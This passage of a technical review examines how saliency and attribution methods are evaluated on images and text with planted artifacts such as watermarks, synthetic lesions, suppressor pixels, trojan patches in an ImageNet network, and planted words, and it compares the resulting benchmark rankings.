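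HalfCAM would score only at chance on attribution share for a small artifact, since it doesn't favour any region. To pass a test with a fixed mask, a map that is the same for every image has to concentrate its attribution inside the mask. Attribution methods that respond strongly to borders or corners can do this by accident if the artifact is placed there.

### Coarse maps and the size of the mark

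The size of the artifact affects every score, and it affects coarse maps most. In the earlier example of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map with one active cell, 56% of the score landed inside a 32 by 32 artifact centred on that cell. Away from the border of a 224 by 224 picture, interpolation spreads the cell's score over 64 by 64 pixels. For a square artifact of side $s$, up to 64 pixels, in the same place, the share is therefore

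$$\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{64}\right)^2\right]^2$$

| Side of artifact | Share of picture | Best share for this map | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.13% | 5% | 43 |
| 16 pixels | 0.51% | 19% | 38 |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 56% | 28 |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 100% | 12 |

The map is the same in all four rows and always points to the right place. Attribution share makes it look poor for the smallest artifact and perfect for the largest. Relative importance ranks the rows in the opposite order. Experimenters should therefore compare Grad-CAM with finer methods at several artifact sizes, because the choice of a single size can determine which method scores better.

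Position also matters. If the centre of the 32 by 32 artifact lies where four cells meet and all four are equally active, 25% of the score lands inside it. In the corner of the picture, interpolation has less room to spread the score, so a single active cell puts 77% inside. The share inside the same artifact can thus be 25%, 56% or 77%, depending on its position relative to a grid that isn't visible in the final map. Random placement averages out these differences.

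The shapes in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* vary in position, size, rotation and colour. Some are deliberately very small, to challenge maps made of soft blobs. The networks still identified the shapes with about 99% accuracy, so random placement didn't prevent them from learning the task. The paper compares each map with the outline of the shape by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching pixels divided by the lengths of the two maps as vectors. For a map that gives every pixel the same score and a shape that fills a fraction $a$ of the picture, this works out as

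$$\text{similarity} = \frac{aD}{\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{aD}} = \sqrt{a}$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. An empty grey map therefore scores 0.14 for a shape that covers 2% of the picture and 0.5 for one that covers a quarter. A similarity of 0.5 could be a good result for the small shape and a worthless one for the large shape.

The paper uses these similarities to judge other measures of map quality. Of these, Average Drop agreed least with the ground truth, both on the shapes and on the cartoon birds of Hesse and colleagues. For coarse maps, the paper proposes RefineCAM, which uses maps from deep layers to clean up the finer but noisier maps from shallow ones. Such a method should do better on small artifacts, but its advantage would be smaller if the artifact were as large as a cell of the coarse map.

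### Moving and resizing the mark

If the artifact's position was fixed during training, moving it in the test images shows whether the network relies on it wherever it appears or only in its usual place. In the linear example, shifting the square 4 pixels down and 4 to the right leaves only 16 of its 64 pixels under the template. The classifier then detects it in 16% of marked images instead of 97.7%. A faithful map of this classifier should keep highlighting the square's original position, even though the square has visibly moved.

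The output has to be checked along with the map:

| After the mark moves | The map follows it | The map stays in the old place |
|---|---|---|
| The output still reacts to the mark | As a faithful map should | The map misses what the network uses |
| The output no longer reacts | The map may just show what is visible | Consistent with a template |

Changing the size of the mark gives similar information. If the square in the linear example grows to 16 by 16 pixels and still covers the template, the classifier detects it as often as before. The gradient map highlights only the original 64 pixels, so its attribution share remains 100%, but its recall against the new outline is only 25%, even though it includes every pixel the classifier uses. If the square instead shrinks to 4 by 4 pixels within the template, the classifier detects it only 16% of the time. The mark then rarely changes the answer,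 so the classifier's map should not be expected to highlight it.

Saliency maps often change more than predictions do when a whole picture moves. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) shifted, scaled and rotated ImageNet pictures and computed a new map for each version. They applied the same change to the original map and measured how closely the two maps correlated. Their score divides the stability of the map by the stability of the predicted probability, so a score of 1 means both are equally stable.

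For a ResNet-50, plain gradients scored 0.25 under shifts and 0.12 under scaling, and integrated gradients scored 0.33 and 0.23. Three variants of LRP scored between 0.53 and 0.79 under shifts and between 0.51 and 0.83 under scaling. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, was the most stable under both, with 0.88 and 0.87. But it did poorly when Tětková and Hansen deleted the pixels it ranked highest, and they cite earlier findings that it partly reconstructs the picture instead of explaining the network. A map that closely follows a moved artifact could also be partly reconstructing the picture.

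These correlations compare maps pixel by pixel. The gradients inside an artifact could change completely after a shift while their total stayed the same, so a method with a low stability score might still give the artifact a steady share of the attribution. An artifact test should measure that share directly at each new position.

Tětková and Hansen also found hardly any difference between networks trained with full and with limited augmentation, and concluded that augmentation doesn't make maps more stable. However, even the limited version included random cropping, resizing and flipping, so neither network learned from objects at a fixed position and size. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about networks trained on a fixed artifact without augmentation. Clark and colleagues trained networks with fixed and with variable watermarks, and got equivalent attribution results for the two.

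## When the artifact's outline is the wrong mask

The obvious ground-truth mask for a planted logo is the logo's outline, and premise 3 is that the network's evidence lies inside it. If the network also uses pixels outside the outline, the test rejects correct maps. If the network uses only part of the logo, the test accepts maps that wrongly highlight the rest.

### Reading an empty edge

Zhou and colleagues imagine pictures with a watermark on the top edge for one class and on the bottom edge for the other. A network can classify them perfectly using the top edge, the bottom edge, or both. If it uses only the top edge, it classifies a picture with the watermark at the bottom by the absence of one at the top. A faithful map then highlights the top edge, where a viewer sees nothing special.

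The joint effective region allows for this. Let $q(m_l, x)$ be the picture $x$ after manipulation $m_l$, such as adding the top watermark. The effective region of one manipulation is the set of pixels it changes, and the joint effective region is the union over all the manipulations in the experiment:

$$\phi_l(x) = \{\, i : [q(m_l, x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}, \qquad \phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

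In the example, this mask covers both edges in every picture, wherever the mark is. Zhou and colleagues criticise the benchmarks of Yang and Kim and of Adebayo and colleagues for using only the manipulation that belongs to the class in question, which can make a correct map fail.

However, the wider mask makes the test more lenient. For the network that looks only at the top edge, a map that highlights a visible mark at the bottom is wrong, yet it gets an attribution share of 100%. The experimenter can expose the error by erasing the bottom mark and finding that the output stays the same. The joint effective region also works only if the marks have fixed positions, because if a mark can appear anywhere, the region covers the whole picture and every map passes.

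### Evidence in a combination

A network may also need to use several objects together. Kim and colleagues built SMERF, a benchmark of letters and boxes, to test this. In each 64 by 64 picture, the letter can be A, B or absent, and the large box (10 by 10 pixels) and the small box (4 by 4) can each be present or absent, which makes 12 kinds of picture. They label the kinds according to a rule and train a network on them. They call the reasoning simple if the rule depends on one object and complex if it depends on several. Some rules leave a few kinds unlabeled, and the experiment omits those.

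| Reasoning | What decides the label | Kinds of picture with no object to highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Whether the large box is present | 6 of 12 |
| Simple | Whether the letter is A or B | 0 of 8 |
| Complex | Whether both boxes are present | 9 of 12 |
| Complex | The large box if the small box is present, otherwise the letter | 0 of 10 |
| Complex | The small box if the large box is present, otherwise the letter | 0 of 10 |
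| Complex | The letter if the small box is present, otherwise the large box | 3 of 10 |
| Complex | The letter if the large box is present, otherwise the small box | 3 of 10 |

They then test the network on new pictures of each kind. Because some kinds differ in only one object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects change the network's answer. It doesn't show that the other objects have no effect on the score, which is what most attribution methods explain.

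The last column counts the kinds of picture for which SMERF's ground truth lists no object, because the label depends on a box being absent. The column shows zero for the fifth rule, but a missing box is still part of the reason for the label in 7 of the 10 kinds. No map could highlight a missing box, but a map that highlights an object the rule ignores is still wrong.

Kim and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell on relevant and irrelevant objects, and counted a map as successful if the relevant share exceeded 0.5. In the simple settings, most of their ten methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and the related DeConvNet did not. Only one variant of DeepLIFT succeeded on every kind of picture under both simple rules. The relevant share also fell as pictures contained more objects, although the rule stayed the same.

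In the complex settings, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5 on average, and the scores of Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped more. By intersection over union, no method reached 0.5. Under the fifth rule, the letter decided the label when the small box was present without the large one, and most methods succeeded on those pictures. All of them failed when the large box was present. Only one variant of LRP succeeded on every kind of picture under a complex rule, and it did so only for the rule about both boxes. That success is narrow because the count includes only pictures with both relevant and irrelevant objects, and this rule has just two such kinds, both boxes with an A and both boxes with a B.

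Integrated gradients maps highlighted almost every object under every rule, so a viewer could not have worked out the rule from them. The large box sometimes looked the most important even when it did not affect the label.

The black background probably helped some methods. If black is coded as zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline and the basic form of LRP give the background a score of zero, whatever the network does. The four methods that failed the simple settings lack this advantage. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far below 0.5 on its worst kind of picture, even with simple reasoning.

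### Pixels that only cancel noise

A network can also use pixels that contain no information about the label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two inputs:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise that affects both inputs. In the cat example, $x_1$ could be a pixel of a translucent logo, with $s = 1$ for cats and $s = -1$ for dogs. The other pixel, $x_2$, lies just outside the logo, and $d$ is the brightness of the photograph at that spot. Since brightness has nothing to do with the animal, $x_2$ alone is useless for telling cats from dogs. Yet the best rule is

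$$x_1 - x_2 = s$$

which is always right. If $d$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a rule that uses only $x_1$ is right $\Phi(1/2) \approx 69\%$ of the time. The pixel outside the logo is a suppressor, and it accounts for the other 31 points.

The gradient of this rule is 1 for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, so half the attribution falls outside the logo. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by the pixel's value. For a picture of a cat, the result depends on the noise:

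| Noise $d$ | Score of the logo pixel | Score of the pixel outside | Share outside the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 40% |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 67% |

The two scores always add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires. In the middle row, the noise happens to hide the logo, and the map assigns the entire score to a pixel that carries no information about the label.

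The suppressor needn't be an exact copy of the noise. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider two inputs whose noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the signal, and the best linear rule has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

This ratio can be arbitrarily large in magnitude. With $c = 0.9$, $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.5$, it is $-3.6$. The gradient map then gives the suppressor 78% of its total score, and accuracy is 87%, compared with the 69% possible from $x_1$ alone. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that credit suppressors. The usual deletion test also credits them, because deleting a suppressor changes the output.

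In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted suppressors in images of 64 by 64 pixels. The images contain shapes made of four blocks, as in Tetris. In the simplest version, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. The mask covers both places in every image, because the empty place is as informative as the shape. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so the pixels beside a shape help estimate the noise underneath it.

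The accuracies suggest that the networks used this. On independent noise, with the shapes mixed in at a weight of 0.03, a linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time. On smoothed noise it was right 100% of the time, even though the shapes were fainter, at a weight of 0.02, presumably because it could subtract the background.

In most settings, the 16 attribution methods scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Attribution share dropped most clearly when the shapes could move and rotate. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors and count attribution outside the shapes as false positives. But if the networks did subtract the background, a faithful map should highlight pixels beside the shape, so the drop alone doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. The moving shapes were also fainter on smoothed noise, with a weight of 0.375 compared with 0.575 on independent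 noise, which may have made them harder for the methods to pick out.

### Must an important pixel predict the label?

Whether the pixel outside the logo belongs in the mask depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a 2021 paper by Wilming and colleagues, sets out two definitions, influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target, and argues that the second should be a precondition for calling a feature important. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a criterion for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has it if a non-zero score for a feature always implies that the feature is associated with the label:

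$$x_j \text{ gets a non-zero score} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

Their case rests on how people use the maps. A radiologist who sees a network highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss the network, when it was only correcting for something in the background. In another of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure varies with age for unrelated reasons, so a good model subtracts the part that age explains, and an attribution method then assigns importance to age. Someone checking for discrimination could easily misread that. Someone looking for shortcuts needs to distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, which affects both the label and another feature and so creates a spurious association. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods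 don't make this distinction.

Zhou and colleagues use the other definition, in which the map should cover all the features the model uses, so the mask would include the pixel outside the logo. There is also a practical reason to include it, since setting that pixel to zero lowers the rule's accuracy from 100% to 69%, and a developer would want to know that. But Zhou and colleagues go too far when they say that any reliance on features independent of the label harms performance. This is true of their example, a white border around randomly chosen pictures, because the border is unrelated to everything else in the image, but it is false for suppressors.

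Some of the disagreement arises because a feature can be changed in two ways. Haufe and colleagues observe that in an example like the one above, the output is independent of the suppressor, and they question whether the model "uses" it at all. If the light in the scene changes, both pixels change together and $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same. But if an experimenter edits only $x_2$ in the image file, the output changes by as much as $x_2$ did. Reliance refers to how the output responds to such an edit, though the change of light better predicts how the network will behave with a new camera.

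The association criterion works poorly when the evidence is a combination of features. In one version of XAI-TRIS, every picture contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the label depends on whether the two signs match. In both classes, each shape is added half the time, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Under a strict reading of the criterion, no pixel should be highlighted. Clark and colleagues include the shapes anyway, because they also accept features that are tied to the label by construction. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it relies on the designer's knowledge, and nobody has such knowledge about an ordinary photograph. The criterion also doesn't penalize omissions, so a map that highlights nothing satisfies it.

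Gjølbye and colleagues look for a middle way. Their starting point is an older technique for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output $\hat{s}$. In the two-pixel example,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, \hat{s}) = \mathrm{Var}(s) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2, \hat{s}) = 0$$

so the suppressor disappears from the map. Their method, PatternLocal, extends this to networks that are not linear. It fits a linear model to the network around one picture, as LIME does, and then computes the covariances over similar pictures from the training data. They use the fitted model's output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task and not the network.

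The PatternLocal paper illustrates the need for its method with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. The suppressor $x_3$ gets half of the gradient's total absolute value when $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, but none when $s_1 = s_2 = 1$. In the paper's simulation, PatternLocal reduced $x_3$'s attribution to almost zero.

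On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the label depended on the two signs or when the shapes moved. But for moving shapes on smoothed noise, it did no better than two filters that detect edges without using the network, and sometimes did worse. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines. They also tuned every method's settings against the true masks, which makes the comparison fair but gives all the methods help they would not have in practice.

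Using covariance to look for shortcuts creates a new risk, because a feature can vary with the output even if the network ignores it. Suppose a third pixel is an exact copy of the signal, $x_3 = s$, and the network ignores it. Its weight is 0, but its covariance with the output is 1. Similarly, if a network has learned only the logo, the cat's face still varies with the output across the training pictures. With the original labels, PatternLocal could therefore highlight a face that the network never used, replacing one kind of false alarm with another. Scrambling the labels at $r = 0.5$ removes this risk because the face and the logo then vary independently.

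Zhou and colleagues' definition is better for testing faithfulness, since a map that omits a suppressor leaves out something that changes the output. Haufe and colleagues' criterion better suits someone who wants to learn from the map what predicts the disease. An experimenter who plants artifacts can avoid most of the problem by making the mark opaque, which leaves no photograph underneath to subtract. The model may still rely somewhat on nearby pixels. If the logo is a white square and some dogs stand in front of a white sky, only the pixels around the square show whether the white is a logo. Adding a narrow margin to the mask would allow for that.

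### When part of the artifact is enough

The outline can also be too large. Panos, Kleint and Zbinden (2023) encountered this problem in *Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence*, while preparing to study solar flares. Their inputs were spectra, which record the Sun's brightness at 240 wavelengths, so their saliency maps have one dimension instead of two. To check their method, they copied 700,000 spectra, added a small artificial disturbance to the centre of each copy, and had a network tell the originals from the copies. The network could succeed only by using the disturbance, because nothing else differed.

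In one run, the Grad-CAM map settled on the disturbance as training went on, and accuracy reached 100%. Two other networks, trained separately, also reached near-perfect accuracy, but their maps covered the disturbance unevenly. Some of the score also remained on the two brightest lines of the spectrum, which were the same in both classes. Panos and colleagues suggest that once a network has found part of the disturbance, it classifies so well that further training does little to make it use the rest.

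If so, the uneven maps may be faithful, because each network needed only the portion it had learned to use. Panos and colleagues treat the unevenness as a defect of the explanation and average the maps of many networks, which gives a symmetrical result. Averaging is reasonable for their purpose, since they care more about which parts of a spectrum precede a flare than about how any one network works. But the average can misdescribe individual networks. If half the networks use the left edge of the disturbance and half use the right, the average map shows both edges, even though no network uses both.

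However, the maps don't prove that the network uses only part of the disturbance. Judging by the sizes of its layers, the network's last feature maps have 22 positions, each responding to a window of 47 of the 240 wavelengths. One filter may respond most strongly when the disturbance is left of centre in that window, and another when it is right of centre. Grad-CAM would then place its peak on different sides of the disturbance, even if both filters used all of it. The score on the bright lines is also ambiguous, because it may be an error or the network may use the lines to estimate what the centre would look like undisturbed, which would make them suppressors.

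Removing the left half of the disturbance, then the right half, then both would show which parts a network relies on. Panos and colleagues don't report such a test.

Clark and colleagues accept that a network may use only some of the pixels in the mask, and that a map showing only those pixels is equally correct. Attribution share doesn't penalise such a map, but it also gives a perfect score to a map that fills the whole outline evenly when the network uses only one edge. To catch that error, the experimenter has to shrink the mask to the part whose removal changes the output.

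## How attribution methods score on planted artifacts

The 2021 results of Zhou and colleagues are the best place to start, because with completely scrambled labels and the joint effective region as the mask, their bird networks leave little doubt about where a map's score should fall. Later benchmarks use more realistic images or test more attribution methods, but their masks are often less certain.

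### Five artifacts on bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and chose artifacts that could get into such a collection by accident.

| Artifact | Region | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Fine detail disappears |
| Darkening | A central circle | Brightness falls, most of all in the middle |
| Hue shift | A stripe | Colours drift one way and then the other |
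| Noise | A stripe | Some pixels take random colours |
| Watermark | A rectangle | Text appears somewhere inside it |

They gave the artifact to one scrambled class and left the other unchanged. They then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, a fast version of SHAP. GradientSHAP takes gradients at points between the picture and each of a set of reference pictures, then multiplies them by the pixel differences between the two.

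None of the five methods consistently put close to 100% of its score in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture. But with nearly a third of the score elsewhere, a viewer could not tell that the bird had contributed almost nothing. SHAP's success also depended strongly on the kind of artifact, so Zhou and colleagues would not trust it on an ordinary network.

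The maps often highlighted the watermark's area better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class by default if there is none. They add that a method like LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create a missing one. GradientSHAP may have had an advantage on pictures without the watermark because it used the whole test set as reference pictures. About half of those had the watermark, so even an unmarked picture differed from many of them inside the watermark's rectangle.

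A method that attributes too little to the artifact could still be useful for comparing networks if it attributes more when a network relies on the artifact more. Zhou and colleagues checked this by computing maps throughout training. Because the labels were scrambled, the artifact's share of the attribution should rise with accuracy. It did so most consistently for SHAP on watermarks, while the trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations.

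Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the artifact was, for example by setting the watermark in type from 7 to 15 pixels high. As long as the network uses the watermark, its size should have little effect on a good map. SHAP's share for watermarks rose with visibility, which they count against the method because people most need help with faint artifacts. Some of the rise may be harmless, though, because larger text fills more of the rectangle, so more of the pixels in the mask differ between the classes.

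In a last experiment, they kept some of the information in the original labels, so the birds again helped predict the label. By their Shapley calculation, the smallest acceptable share for the artifact falls as the labels become more reliable. SHAP's share fell for watermarks, and the gradient's share stayed near the predicted range for pictures with a watermark. Neither method followed the prediction for the other four artifacts. Whether the two species looked alike also made no clear difference, although a network should gain more from the bird when the species are easy to tell apart.

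### Lesions on noise and on brain scans

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same artifact is equally easy to find on different backgrounds. They put two round lesions, each 10 pixels across, into images of 140 by 192 pixels and trained networks to tell these images from ones without lesions. One set of images had backgrounds of smooth random noise and the other had slices of real brain scans, with the lesions in identical places. Average accuracy was 98.3% on noise and 94.2% on brains. The lesions were the only difference between the classes, so the networks must have relied on them.

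The plain gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds. The basic form of LRP did well on brains but less well on noise, while PatternNet, which estimates from data what signal each unit responds to, did better on noise. Guided Backprop, DeConvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background instead of picking out the lesions. Budding and colleagues analysed only the best of three networks for each background, so some of the difference between backgrounds may be due to the particular networks chosen.

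The choice of score also mattered. The AUC, here the probability that a random lesion pixel outscores a random background pixel, was fairly high for almost every method, including some whose maps looked poor, because the lesions cover only about 0.6% of the image. If a map ranks all 157 or so lesion pixels above 98% of the background and below the remaining 2%, its AUC is 0.98, yet about 530 background pixels score higher than any lesion pixel. Budding and colleagues considered two scores based on precision more reliable.

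On brain scans without lesions, the gradient, LRP and a method related to PatternNet highlighted spots that looked like lesions. Budding and colleagues call these spots spurious. They may be, but a network that detects lesions could also have responded to a lesion-like spot before other evidence outweighed it. The map would then be correct to include that spot.

Budding and colleagues recommended further tests with lesions in both classes, which would give every image something to highlight. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, built such a test. They placed three to five lesions at random in each brain scan, all round in one class and all irregular in the other. They measured roundness by comparing a lesion's area $A$ with that of a circle of the same perimeter $p$:

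$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle scores 1. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

Oliveira and colleagues took two versions of VGG-16, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on classifying brain scans by sex, and fine-tuned different numbers of layers on the lesions. All the networks except those with the fewest fine-tuned layers were more than 90% accurate. The researchers scored the maps by relevance rank accuracy, the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that lie in the lesions, on the 2,371 test images that every network had classified correctly.

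The networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate, but their maps were often worse. When fine-tuning had changed only a few layers, their maps scored lower with every attribution method. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, pretraining on brain scans gave better maps throughout. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the method and the network, so testing one network isn't enough to establish a ranking of methods.

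Oliveira and colleagues suspect that features learned for cats and dogs remain in the ImageNet networks and interfere with methods that pass signals backwards. But the two kinds of network may have used different parts of the lesions. The design shows where the information is but not how much of it each network used, and one lesion is enough to identify the class. If an image has four lesions of equal size and the network uses one, a faithful map might score only 25%. The maps did generally leave out some lesions. Scores also varied from very good to very poor between images, which they see as a serious risk for anyone relying on a single map. Some of that variation could come from the networks rather than the attribution methods.

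Gjølbye and colleagues adopted these lesions for a 2025 benchmark, on slices of 128 by 128 pixels. Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, object that such handmade lesions don't look enough like real disease. They trained two image generators to draw lesions inside chosen boxes and leave every pixel outside unchanged, so the boxes set a definite outer limit for the mask.

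So far, the generators have learned from the handmade lesions of Oliveira and colleagues, so the lesions they produce are unlikely to be more realistic than those. A statistical measure of the distance between sets of images also provides little evidence of realism. For one generator, the distance to the images with lesions was 41.69, compared with 41.75 for healthy scans. Wilming and colleagues point out that a small edit barely changes a measure of whole images. They also judge the lesions convincing by eye, but that doesn't show that a network would treat them like real ones.

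### Trojans in an ImageNet network

A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong answer, usually planted by altering some of the training data. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects. For example, a fork in the picture was meant to make the network answer "cicada". The researchers tested 16 attribution methods, but only on the patches, which have an obvious mask marking where the trigger is.

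The patches showed a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each was 64 by 64 pixels, or 8.2% of the picture, and appeared at a random position in one of every 3,000 training pictures. Casper and colleagues varied the colours, added noise and blurred the edges so that the network could not just learn to look for a sharp border. On new pictures, the patches produced the planted answer in 92% to 98% of cases, which is direct evidence that the network relied on them. The ordinary objects produced it in only 31% to 43% of cases and would have been a much weaker basis for a test.

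We can be more certain that the network relies on a patch than that the mask covers everything the network relies on. Two of the patches are each meant to work on only one class of picture. The green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", and the strawberry makes it label a red wolf "goose". The network therefore needs to recognise the wallet as well as the star, so a faithful map might highlight both, but the mask contains only the star.

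Casper and colleagues scored each map by its correlation, pixel by pixel, with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They tested two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, on 100 pictures. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently. The gradient, LIME and three other perturbation methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues warn against concluding that occlusion would find every kind of fault, since it has known difficulties with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

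### Planted words

The same kind of test works for text, where an attribution method scores words instead of pixels. Zhou and colleagues randomly relabelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks were over 97% accurate, which they could achieve only by using the articles.

Their first networks had an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight before combining the words into one representation of the review. Many people read these weights as a measure of importance. In the first network, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the weight. Over 11 training runs, their share of the weight averaged 10.3%.

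In another version, the articles in the first half of a review matched the label and those in the second half did not. The matching articles made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention weight on average, but the standard deviation between training runs was 25.7 percentage points. One network put all its attention on the matching articles. Retraining did not reproduce this, so someone who had trained only that network would have concluded that attention was reliable.

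The network may have used an article that has a low weight. It processes the review in both directions before it assigns weights, so the representation of a neighbouring word can already contain information about the article. The weights may therefore correctly describe which positions the network drew on but still mislead a reader about which words mattered.

Zhou and colleagues also tested networks that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone. With one kind of article, nearly all of these networks selected articles almost perfectly. When the researchers added articles that did not match the label, the networks often selected those too, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. The selected words determined the answer, but not all of them contributed to it.

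*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) concludes from further experiments on text that a method's performance depends on the task. It also finds that planting a single word is too simple a test to show whether a method would help with more complex shortcuts. It argues that the top of the ranking matters most for debugging, since that is where a person will look. Results in an earlier study were poor by this standard, with the planted word scoring highest only 12% to 13% of the time in a collection of film reviews.

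### Why the rankings differ

GradientSHAP was the best method on Zhou and colleagues' bird images, but it did not beat an edge detector on average in Casper and colleagues' benchmark. Both results can be right because the two studies treated negative scores differently. Zhou and colleagues used absolute values, so negative scores inside the artifact counted in the method's favour. Casper and colleagues compared values between −1 and 1 with the mask, so positive and negative scores inside the patch could cancel out.

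Four imaginary maps of a 64 by 64 patch in a 224 by 224 picture show how large the effect can be.

| Map | Attribution share | Correlation with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Even score over the whole patch | 100% | 1.00 |
| Even score over a quarter of the patch | 100% | 0.48 |
| Half the patch at +1 and half at −1 | 100% | 0 |
| Even score over a 128 by 128 square around the patch | 25% | 0.43 |

The fourth map has a much higher correlation than the third, even though the third puts all of its score on the patch and the fourth puts three quarters of its score on pixels that don't matter. Methods that multiply gradients by pixel values often give opposite signs to neighbouring pixels, which can greatly lower their correlation. Occlusion does better on this measure because it removes whole blocks and so tends to produce smooth maps. Someone who only wants to know where to look might reasonably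 prefer the fourth map to the third, but the correlations do not show that the third is less faithful.

The type and position of the artifact can also change how the methods rank. Most bird photographs have the bird near the middle, where the darkening is, while the blur affects only the surroundings. An attribution method that always favoured the bird would score well on the darkening and badly on the blur, even if the network relied equally on both. An average over artifacts therefore depends on how many of each kind the benchmark contains.

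The artifact's area, which affects coarse maps most, is 0.6% of the image in one benchmark, 8.2% in another and an average of 40% in a third. The background can matter as much, as it did with noise and brain backgrounds and when Kim and colleagues replaced plain black with photographs. Occlusion came first in one benchmark and SHAP in another, but with so many differences between benchmarks, this is weak evidence of which is better, particularly since Zhou and colleagues did not test occlusion.

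### When the user does not know the artifact

All of these benchmarks score a region that the experimenter has already chosen. A person looking for an unknown shortcut has to choose the region, and first has to come across a picture that contains the artifact. In the trojaned network, each patch appeared in one of every 3,000 training pictures. The chance of finding a given patch among 100 randomly chosen training pictures is

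$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3000}\right)^{100} \approx 3.3\%$$

A person would need to look at about 2,080 pictures to have an even chance of seeing one with the trigger. Casper and colleagues removed this difficulty by giving the attribution methods pictures that already contained the trigger. They favour methods that generate pictures designed to make the model give a particular answer, because these don't require a picture with the trigger. People looked at the generated pictures and tried to recognise the trigger among eight options. The researchers found these methods more practical for debugging than attribution, but still in need of much improvement.

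In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared networks trained with and without a planted artifact, using three measures that are each based on how similar two maps are.

| Measure | Maps compared | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The artifact network's map of a marked picture, and the mask | Low similarity |
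| Cause for concern | The two networks' maps of the same unmarked picture | High similarity |
| False alarm | The two networks' maps of the same marked picture | High similarity |

The first measure is the usual artifact test. The second tests whether a user looking at the map for an unmarked picture would notice a problem. If both networks produce the same map, the user has no reason to suspect the one that relies on the artifact. The third tests whether a map makes a network that never learned the artifact appear to rely on it.

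The study found the methods ineffective when the user did not know the artifact, especially if it was hard to see, as with a blurred background. The methods also tended to indicate that a network relied on an artifact when it did not. If a network can use either the artifact or the object, its map of an unmarked picture may correctly show only the object, so high similarity on the second measure is not always an error.

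*Auditing Visualizations*, a 2022 paper by Denain and Steinhardt, likewise compares normal networks with ones that have planted faults, such as a trojan. It tests only whether the visualizations differ, so it needs no mask. Existing methods could detect networks that behaved very abnormally, but they struggled with subtler faults. They also often failed to identify the images responsible, such as those containing the misleading cue. Casper and colleagues note that this approach requires training several networks. A hospital that has bought a single network, for example, has no normal version to compare it with.

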